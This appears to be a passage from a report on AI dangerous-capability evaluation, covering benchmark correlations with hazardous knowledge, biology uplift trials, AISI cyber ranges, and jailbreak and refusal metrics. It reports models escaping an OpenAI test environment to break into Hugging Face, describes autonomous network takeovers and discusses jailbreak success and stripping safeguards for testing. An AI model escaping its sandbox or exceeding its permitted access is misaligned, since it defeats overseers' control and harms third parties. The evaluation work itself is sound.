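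One of the safety benchmarks was WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues scored it in reverse, giving models higher marks for knowing less. Its correlation with general ability was −87.5% for biosecurity, −81.1% for chemical security and −86.0% for cybersecurity, which means that more capable models tended to know more hazardous information. These correlations are about as strong as the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

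The wide range of models tested probably inflates that result. They ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, a tiny model, to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger open models of early 2024. Age predicts reading ability much better across a whole school than within one class. Similarly, a general score that separates tiny models from large ones may not separate leading models from each other.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Most of the questions cover ordinary science, and 304 concern specific hazards. Those 304 alone ranked the models in almost the same order as the full set, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Eleven of the 12 models were less accurate on the hazard questions, by up to 7.3 percentage points.

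This result also has weaknesses. The full set includes the 304 hazard questions, which raises the correlation slightly. Of those 304, 265 are about chemistry, so the study offers little evidence about biology. The 12 models again span a wide range, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.5. The order also changed near the top. GPT-5.5 led on the full set, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro led on the hazard questions by a margin too small to distinguish from chance, and Kimi-K3 fell from second to fourth.

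Jin and colleagues' scoring can also understate what a model knows, because it counts an empty reply as a wrong answer even when a developer's filter has blocked a hazardous question without comment. This effect may not be minor, since one model returned nothing in 78.6% of its turns in the study's separate tests of resistance to misuse.

Jin and colleagues argue that the knowledge a non-expert attacker lacks is ordinary science, which would make a general science score itself a partial measure of danger. This seems right, but an attacker could also learn ordinary science from a library, so a high score does not show that the model provides anything new.

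### A model far above the line

A correlation describes a group of models, whereas a company has to decide about one. The usual way to turn the first into a prediction for the second is a linear regression:

yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is model *i*'s general score and yᵢ is its score on a test of dangerous ability. The numbers α and β define the straight line that best fits the models already tested. The residual εᵢ is how far model *i* lies above or below that line.

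For example, suppose the fitted line is y = 5 + 0.6x and most models fall within 8 points of it (these numbers are invented).

| Model | General score | Predicted dangerous-ability score | Actual score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 41 | 43 | +2 |
| B | 80 | 53 | 51 | −2 |
| C | 70 | 47 | 74 | +27 |

Model C's general score is between those of A and B. Its developer has trained it further on years of virology laboratory records, and it is now much better than B at explaining why a difficult procedure keeps failing. Anyone who looked only at general scores would worry most about B. If general scores closely predict this ability in a hundred other models, adding C barely lowers the correlation, so a high published correlation is no evidence that such models don't exist.

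The typical error is also larger than a correlation near 90% may suggest. For an ordinary linear correlation r, the spread of the residuals is √(1 − r²) times the spread of the scores themselves. With r = 0.875, that comes to 0.48, so knowing the general score removes only about half of the uncertainty about the dangerous one. (Ren and colleagues' figures are correlations of ranks, so the formula applies to them only roughly.)

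The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an "unlearning" method that lowered models' scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, while largely preserving their general abilities. Extra training on hazardous material should be able to raise WMDP scores, again with little change in general abilities. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model could try this privately, and the original model's published general score could not be used to predict the result.

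### General scores as a trigger for further tests

The best argument for general benchmarks is that they can signal possible danger even if they don't measure it accurately. They cost little to run, and developers run them anyway. If a new model does much better than its predecessor across many subjects, its developer has reason to suspect that it has also improved at something harmful, and can bring in specialists to find out. General scores might even signal a danger that no specialised test covers.

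Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn this idea into a procedure. What they most want to know is a model's uplift, which they define as how well people perform a harmful task with the model divided by how well they perform it without. Trials with human participants can take months, and new models arrive much faster. They therefore propose forecasting uplift from public benchmark scores:

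U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is that benchmark's weight, estimated from past trials. A developer would fit the weights once and use them to forecast the uplift of each minor new version. It would run a new human trial when the forecast passed a set threshold, and would also do occasional spot checks. The benchmarks could differ by field, with graduate-level biology exams helping to predict biological uplift and coding tests helping to predict cyber uplift.

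There is not yet enough data to make this proposal work. Vaccaro and colleagues compiled a table of public trials, but it has only nine numerical estimates of uplift, across four kinds of task. Seven come from Anthropic's reports, and two of those, 2.1 and 1.5, appear to be for the same model on the same kind of task. If so, no formula based on that model's benchmark scores could have predicted both.

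The EU's AI Act already uses a cruder general measure, the amount of computation used in training. This is usually what places a model in the "systemic risk" group, which faces the strictest duties. Ren and colleagues' data give this approach some support. Among the models whose training computation they could estimate, computation correlated with hazardous biological knowledge even more closely than the general capabilities score did, at 91.1% after undoing the reversed scoring. But a rule based on computation would miss model C, because extra training on a narrow subject can use very little computation.

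Developers' documents give examples of scores that trigger further tests, but those scores come from specialised tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades such documents, quotes one provider's plan. The provider begins with public benchmarks in biology and cyber offence, including the biology part of WMDP. It then plans deeper tests, such as comparing a model's answers about biological weapons with experts' answers and, more ambitiously, running safe laboratory trials in which some participants have a model's help. The review gives the plan little credit for precision because the plan names no score that would trigger further action.

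According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better than earlier Gemini models in Google's cyber tests, though it stayed below the level that Google's safety framework treats as critical. This improvement led Google to plan more frequent testing and speed up its work on safeguards.

General benchmarks are far cheaper than human trials, but narrow tests are a better place to start because a multiple-choice biology test can cost about as little as MMLU and measures dangerous knowledge more directly. General scores are still useful as a backstop in fields that no specialised test covers. A jump in a general score is a sound reason to run more tests, but the lack of one is weak grounds for skipping them, because a model like C would show no jump.

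### Saturation, contamination and the gap between knowing and doing

Even as a backstop, a general benchmark can fail. One way is saturation, when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. On the invented line above, two models with general scores of 97 and 98 have predicted dangerous-ability scores of 63.2 and 63.8. One of them might be 20 points better than the other at solving hard laboratory problems, but the general test can't show that difference when both scores are near the maximum. It also can't show a jump in ability, and detecting jumps was the main reason for using it as a trigger.

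A harder benchmark gives scores room to rise again, but researchers then have to collect new data and fit a new line relating those scores to dangerous capabilities. Even without a new benchmark, the old relationship may not hold for newer models. Ren and colleagues found that some older tests of robustness to misleading text correlated strongly with general ability, and suggest that these tests may have measured something distinct from general ability in earlier models.

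Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies, end up in a model's training data. The model can then score well from memory. Prandi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. They also cite a wider study that found signs that many leading models had memorised test questions.

If only the new model has memorised the questions, its inflated general score errs on the side of caution, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. But if the older models behind the fitted line had memorised them too, the line predicts too little danger for a given general score. Testers could then miss a real danger in a new model with a score that isn't inflated. Contamination can also affect the specialised test, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns, and make a model seem more capable in biology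 than it is.

A more basic problem is that the correlations are between scores on written tests. The same review notes that accuracy on written tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. Ren and colleagues measured whether models choose the right answers to questions about hazardous subjects, and nobody in the study tried to make anything hazardous. Their conclusion that the potential for weaponisation rises significantly with general capability therefore goes further than their data.

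Producing an answer in words is harder than recognising one. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four models on knowledge of drug production, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud, taken from manuals and forums that criminals use. DeepSeek-V3 did best on the multiple-choice questions, with 62% correct. On open questions, its answers contained only 17% of the key terms the researchers were looking for, the lowest share of the four. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, its share rose to 27%, the highest of the four. Counting key terms is a rough measure because it penalises correct answers that use other words. Still, for the same subject matter, the models' ranking depended on the form of the question and the wording of the prompt.

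The gap between an exam and an actual plan may be wider or narrower for an enterprise agent, because its harness can provide searches, files and tools that an exam leaves out.

### Why refusal and jailbreak scores don't measure danger

Developers also publish how often a model refuses harmful requests. A related measure, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests a model answers when testers use a jailbreak, a technique for getting around its refusals. These numbers seem more relevant to misuse than an exam score, and a company comparing two models might reasonably consider the one that refuses more often to be less dangerous.

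They measure only part of the danger. Jin and colleagues write the expected harm of a model's answers as

EH = (1 − RR) × H

RR is the share of harmful requests that get no compliant answer, because the model refuses or returns nothing. H is the average severity of the compliant answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. A refusal score measures only RR. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model answers 60% of harmful requests with vague material of severity 10, and another answers 2% with expert instructions of severity 90. Their expected harm is 6 and 1.8, so the second looks safer on average, but someone planning an attack can keep trying until the model gives a useful answer. If each attempt at the second model has an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing expert instructions at least once.

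Real models with similar hazardous knowledge can also differ widely in how well they refuse. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were only 1.3 points apart on the hazard questions. But when Jin and colleagues had an automated attacker press each model over five rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5 scored about 95 to 97 out of 100 for resistance, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 71 to 76. Models with stronger resistance did not give less usable answers when they did comply. Claude-Opus-4 was better at chemistry than at biology but resisted much less well in chemistry (82, against 97 in biology), so its refusals in one field were a poor guide to its refusals in the other.

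Other measurements also suggest that capability and safety are only weakly related. In Ren and colleagues' data, resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had correlations of only −28% to −43% with general ability, so more capable models tended to resist slightly less well. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between its safety score and a widely used rating of general quality. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' hazardous biological knowledge with their refusals and concluded that the two "may be independent".

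A high attack success rate can also exaggerate danger, because an answer that sounds criminal may be wrong. Yan and colleagues noted that six jailbreak methods could get GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama3-8B to answer nearly every request in a standard set of harmful ones, according to a GPT-4 judge. They doubted that the models knew enough for all those answers to be useful. They gave four models a knowledge test, asking each multiple-choice question three times with the options in a different order. On average, the models got 48% to 58% of the questions right all three times. Their accuracy on true-or-false questions was mostly between 61% and 67%, where guessing would give 50%.

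The researchers also report that models answered 82% to 84% of questions correctly at least once in three tries, which they interpret as a sign of considerable hidden knowledge. That interpretation is too generous, because a model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in three tries 58% of the time.

They then tested the judges by taking harmful answers based on real criminal knowledge and replacing all the factual content with false information while keeping the malicious tone. Four models each judged the altered answers under five published sets of instructions. In 13 of the 20 combinations, the judge still flagged at least 80% of these worthless answers as successful jailbreaks. One combination flagged none, so the outcome depends heavily on the choice of judge and instructions. Jin and colleagues found a milder bias in the same direction. Their own judge model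 rated answers 18.4 points more harmful on average than three human experts did.

Yan and colleagues show a mismatch between jailbreak success and knowledge, but they don't measure a correlation between the two. The success rates come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama3-8B, while the main knowledge scores come from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. The topics are ordinary crimes rather than mass-casualty weapons. The answer key may also be unreliable, because it relies on underground sources, and the paper describes much of the available information on harmful activities as fragmentary, outdated or wrong. A model could therefore have lost marks for a correct answer that contradicted an inaccurate source.

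The same study gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the models' patchy knowledge for safety. The researchers rewrote 50 harmful tasks as 150 harmless ones with a similar structure and asked the models to plan them. A judge model scored all four models at about 0.85 out of 1 for completeness. If that planning ability carries over to the harmful tasks, the models mainly lacked reliable facts, which an attacker could supply by training an open-weight model on good sources. The model's original refusal and exam scores would then be irrelevant.

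## How specialised dangerous-capability evaluations work

To build a dangerous-capability evaluation, designers first pick a harm, rather than a subject to write questions about, as they would for a general benchmark. They work out what someone would have to do to cause the harm and which parts people usually fail at. Then they test whether a model can do those parts or help a person do them.

Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes argued for such tests in 2023, in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. Developers already tested their models for bias, false statements and toxic language. The paper proposed adding tests for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50 casualties in California's law. A few such tests already existed. Before the release of GPT-4, a team at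 the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could spread and sustain itself without human help. OpenAI and its outside testers tested it on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals.

The same paper suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. A capability test built on that assumption ignores the model's refusals, which count later, when the developer decides whether its safeguards are strong enough for the abilities the testers found.

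### Working backwards from a harm

CSIS's 2026 introduction to the subject, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, compares an attacker to someone standing on a ladder below a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how many people would die. The rungs are whatever the actor already has, such as training, money, equipment, materials and helpers. A model can add rungs by writing code or explaining why an experiment failed, but it can't add all of them. For example, it can explain how uranium enrichment works but can't supply the uranium or the centrifuges.

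On this account, the same answer can be harmless to give one person and dangerous to give another. A technician at the laboratory company has training, a bench and an account with suppliers. If the technician lacks only an explanation of why a procedure keeps failing, the model could provide the last thing they need to cause serious harm. A member of the public who gets the same explanation would still lack the training, equipment and materials.

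A little arithmetic shows why testers concentrate on the difficult steps. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a lone attacker who reaches each one has a 90%, 80%, 2% and 50% chance of completing it (the numbers are invented). The chance of completing all four is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0072, or about 0.7%.

A model that makes the second step certain raises this to 0.9%, while one that increases the probability of the third step from 2% to 20% raises it to 7.2%, ten times the original figure. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, uses the name "bottleneck assessment" for a test of whether a model can remove an obstacle like the third step.

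The full process runs as follows:

1. Testers write down a threat model, which states who causes the harm, by what steps and with what resources. One might describe a trained technician who works alone and has access to an ordinary laboratory.
2. Specialists in the field judge which steps would usually stop that person.
3. Testers choose proxy tasks. They can't have anyone build a weapon, so they look for a harmless or contained task that needs the same skills.
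4. They run the tasks with a strongly elicited model, which means that they try to bring out its full ability. Otherwise a poor result may reflect only a half-hearted test.
5. The developer compares the result with a threshold, ideally one it set in advance.
6. It decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, restrict who can use it, or wait.

An error at any stage carries through to the decision. If the threat model omits a route to the harm, nobody will write a task for it. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* lists unknown threat models among the main limits of these tests. CSIS recommends that testers also report which physical obstacles and human tasks remain, and whether the same ability would help defenders.

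### Biology, from exam questions to written plans

Biological tests vary a good deal in how directly they measure a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. Multiple-choice knowledge tests such as WMDP are the least direct. If a model does badly on one despite the testers' best efforts to get good answers from it, it probably can't guide anyone through the harder work of making a weapon, but a high score shows only that the model can recognise correct statements.

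Troubleshooting tests come closer to measuring what an attacker would need, because experiments often fail and someone working in secret can't ask a colleague why. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Until recently, developers could cite models' poor results on such tests as a reason to think the risk was low. METR argues that they no longer can, because models now outperform experts on most of the tests. However, high scores don't demonstrate the risk, because specialists write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and recognise a wrong answer.

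An uplift trial tests how well novices perform with a model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues count only the help that a model gives beyond conventional tools, so the comparison group should have internet access. Trials of written work have found large effects. CSIS describes one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (The ratio of success rates would be smaller. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 34% with a model, not 47%.) *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) discusses another trial, in which novices with models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices without them.

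Nobody in either trial had to keep cells alive or find out why a culture had died. A plan that experts judge feasible might still fail when the person who wrote it tries to carry it out, and only a laboratory trial can show how often that happens.

### 153 novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. After everyone had four hours of training in how to use models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers. The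 other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

The participants worked on five tasks that together simulate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a safe stand-in virus. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model.

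Very few people finished the core sequence, and the group with models did slightly worse:

| Share completing all three core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do without a model and how much a model would help.

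Only nine people succeeded in total, and the difference between 5.2% and 6.6% is a single person, which means almost nothing. The group with models did better on most of the other measurements. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly wider and statistically significant. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the group with models completed the step.

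The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model to get a better estimate than any one task could provide. They estimate that access to language models makes success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the lower end, access would make success less likely. The upper end is more useful for judging risk, because it suggests that a threefold or fourfold effect on a typical task is unlikely for these models and these users. But the researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

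The data don't support multiplying the 1.4 across the three core tasks to conclude that models nearly triple the chance of completing the sequence. The same statistical model gives a direct estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The tasks also depended on each other, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus.

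### What the null result leaves open

The trial had too few successes to reliably detect a moderate effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that models had no effect, although it does count against the larger effects that many experts expected.

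The trial also left out some work that a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants completed separate tasks rather than one continuous project, and the DNA task was simpler than the work an attacker would do. In these respects, an attacker would face a harder job than the participants. But an attacker might also use the models better. Two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture might help a model give useful advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

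The age of the models matters more. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial and did most of their work with earlier models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. The analysis gives some idea of what better models might change.

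They looked closely at the DNA task, which begins with the computational problem of choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. The notebooks suggested that inexperience in the lab explained fewer of these failures than the count implied, because many participants had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt, which puts the success rate at the bench at 41% instead of 21%.

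Bad advice from the models therefore caused part of what had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they think a new trial could find a larger effect. The forecast is reasonable, but it is based on old records, and 17 of the 29 people who had the right plan still failed to carry it out.

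There appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so how much protection inexperience provides is still open to argument. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals should not rely on attackers lacking them. The 2025 trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder. But the DNA and virus tasks were harder than the experts had expected, so the specialists who choose the "difficult steps" for a test can overestimate or underestimate how hard a step is.

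Automation may also weaken the barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. The person making the request doesn't need the skills to do the experiment. AutoDNA still depended on people to build it, prepare its chemicals and fix some breakdowns, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with it.

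For a company with trained scientists, the most important limitation may be that the participants were novices. A working laboratory technician has more experience, and could ask better questions and notice more of the wrong answers. As an example of what experts can achieve, CSIS describes researchers who used genomic language models, which generate DNA sequences, to design viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs and obtained 16 working viruses, but needed specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. METR considers trials of expert uplift essential but much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no standard way to score research that nobody has done before.

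### Cyber: single challenges and whole networks

Testers can come much closer to the real activity when evaluating cyberattacks than when evaluating biological threats. A model's output can itself be a cyberattack, whereas a written answer about biology is still several physical steps away from any harm.

The simpler cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a computer system with a weakness, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on these challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any at that level before April 2025.

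A challenge of this kind isolates one or two skills. A real intruder has to explore a network, break into one machine, use it to reach the next, and adjust the plan when something fails. To test whether a model can do all of this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model can attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

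Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The average is useful because counting only complete takeovers would have given Opus 4.6 and a much weaker model the same score of zero. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit.

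A newer version of the model did better a month later. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also solved AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The Cooling Tower result matters more for physical harm because that range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier version had failed it, but AISI had warned against taking comfort from this because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the part that would have tested its ability to attack industrial controls.

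The ranges are easier targets than many real networks. They had no security staff trying to stop the intruder and lacked some common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The best models now finish both ranges, so AISI also needs harder ones to distinguish between those models' abilities. It plans to add active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

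### How far a cyber score measures risk

Even a realistic cyber range measures only what a model can do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at Cisco, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that many cyber evaluations treat success at a task as direct evidence of risk. An ordinary risk assessment identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. By their account, a capability score identifies the hazard but gives only part of the information needed to estimate its frequency.

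A model changes the threat only if attackers choose to use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that attackers are likely to adopt a model if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires less skill, or helps them avoid detection. The damage then depends on how capable and destructive those attackers are, whether the model makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables people who could not attack before.

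Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal money or passwords. Language models write fluent emails cheaply, and several studies had shown that they could produce convincing phishing messages. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. An industry group saw a sharp fall in phishing and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. If so, access to cheap domains had limited phishing more than the ability to write good emails.

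Writing fluent phishing emails may also be the wrong proxy task. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of how convincing an email sounds would then measure an ability those scammers don't want.

Later developments weaken part of this argument. The two researchers tested models as assistants for cyberattacks and found only moderate accuracy. They rated that use as a moderate risk because it gave attackers limited operational advantages and had limited potential for impact. Models have improved a great deal since then, and AISI's ranges test a connected attack rather than isolated skills. There is also strong evidence that these abilities exist outside benchmarks. CSIS describes how models in an internal OpenAI cyber evaluation left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the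 systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

No criminal compared the available tools and chose a model for the Hugging Face break-in, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers will use one. It also injured no one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published a month before the break-in, notes that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Defenders can use the same abilities. Hugging Face reported using AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

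To assess harm to people, testers mostly lack an estimate of the damage an attack would do. A model that takes over an accounting firm's network is unlikely to kill anyone, but the same skill might be the difficult step in poisoning a town through its water utility. A test on a 32-step cyber range can't distinguish between these cases unless testers add the utility's equipment and its protections to the threat model.

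### From a score to a decision

Many leading developers have published policies that link test results to protective measures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such a policy in 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Each company commits to evaluating its models for severe risks and to reducing those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability measures.

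The decision is easiest when the new model is weaker than an old one. A developer might check whether the new model consistently scores lower on biology tests than a model it has already judged safe enough to release. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. It saves a lot of work, but it relies on the earlier judgement being right and doesn't help if the new model scores higher.

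A template policy from METR uses less intensive tests to decide when more intensive evaluations are necessary. The developer compares its models on benchmarks with the frontier models of early 2024 and with human experts. It also confirms that it has not specially trained its models on chemical or biological data. If any of the template's conditions stops holding, the developer has to run the more intensive evaluations and check the results against thresholds for hazardous capability. The condition on training data would trigger these evaluations for model C in the previous section, whose extra training on virology records made it dangerous without raising its general score.

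Choosing the threshold is partly a value judgement. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices counts as meaningful. METR suggests that an increase of, say, 15 percentage points in a future trial would now be easier to interpret, because the 2025 trial established how novices perform without models. Somebody would still have to decide whether 15 points is acceptable, which depends on how many people might attempt an attack and how many victims each successful attack would have, and a laboratory trial doesn't measure either.

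Time is a more practical obstacle. METR says developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The laboratory work in the 2025 trial took eight weeks, and four people spent more than a year on the whole project. Four new frontier models appeared while it was running. Cost is less of a problem. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, both biology benchmarks. A benchmark is cheap to run again on the next model, but METR points out that models now surpass the experts on most benchmarks within months, which makes repeating them much less useful.

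METR therefore proposes running laboratory trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that developers apply to each model. Between trials, a model might turn out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested. METR considers this tolerable for a closed model if misuse is unlikely, since the developer can tighten the safeguards later. This reasoning doesn't apply to any release the developer can't reverse, such as an open-weight model, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. METR also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Recent filters for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

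A worrying result doesn't have to lead to a ban. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, as Epoch AI recounts, and worked with other companies on cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's choice was partly about who should have the model and how defenders could prepare. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* similarly recommended in 2023 that developers widen access gradually as they gather evidence of safety, and keep evaluating after release. It also recommended new tests when a model gains access to more tools, as happens when the laboratory company connects a model to its purchasing system.

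That company sees little of this process. It buys a model that the developer has already decided to sell, then runs its own tests to answer a different question. The table compares the main kinds of test. A "pass" here means a result that gives no reason to hold back the agent or model. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model passes if it could neither do the harmful task nor meaningfully help with it.

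| | Company tests | General-purpose benchmarks | Specialised dangerous-capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does the agent do its job and follow the company's rules? | How does the model's broad ability compare with that of other models? | Can the model do, or help a person do, a difficult step towards a particular severe harm? |
| Model version used | The model as sold, with its safeguards, inside the company's own harness | Usually the developer's model in a standard test set-up, without the company's tools | Ideally a version with refusals and filters reduced, good tools and a large computing budget |
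| Cost | Mostly staff time, plus the cost of building a realistic sandbox | Low for each run, because the questions already exist | About $0.4 million to $2.9 million to create a leading biology benchmark, which is then cheap to rerun; $1.9 million for the 2025 laboratory trial |
| What a pass establishes | The agent handled the situations tested. It says almost nothing about help with weapons. | A low score suggests limited ability overall, but the model could still be strong in one dangerous subject. | If testers tried hard and the step is essential, good evidence against that route for that kind of attacker. Other routes and later models remain open. |
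| What a fail establishes | A fault that the company should fix, and a route to mass harm only if the agent controls something lives depend on | A high score is a reason to run specialised tests, not evidence of a particular danger. | The model can help with a step that matters. Whether an attack becomes likely also depends on safeguards, the attacker's other resources and the remaining steps. |

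## Why the configuration tested decides what is found

An AI system's test score depends on its configuration as well as its model. The configuration includes the safeguards left on, the harness and its tools, the instructions, and how much computation the system may use before the tester stops it. Let S(m, c) be how well model *m* does on a task under configuration *c*. The most that the model can do is then

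A(m) = the highest value of S(m, c) over every configuration *c* that anyone could build.

Testers can try only a few configurations. Leaving aside luck in a small sample, a test under one configuration c₀ establishes that

A(m) ≥ S(m, c₀).

A measured capability is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI used for cyberattacks, applies this to developers' own evaluations. A developer finds only the capabilities that its prompts, software and training budget bring out, and an outsider with a better harness or more computing power may bring out more. The paper recommends that developers publish each result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions.

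The bound applies only to the task tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that if a task is precise enough for a benchmark, developers can train models on tasks like it, so a model may do better on the benchmark than on messier real work. Benchmarks can also understate ability, because an agent may fail due to a CAPTCHA, a refusal or a crashed server, which have little to do with the skill being tested. Testers can't practically clear such obstacles by hand across hundreds of tasks, but they can for a handful, and so can a patient attacker. For misuse, the best result someone can get with effort therefore matters more than the average.

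### Refusal and ability

A company normally tests an agent with the model's refusals and filters switched on, because that is the product it buys. If a tester at the laboratory company asks the procurement agent for help with a toxin and the agent refuses, the company learns that a safeguard worked on that request, but very little about whether the model could have helped.

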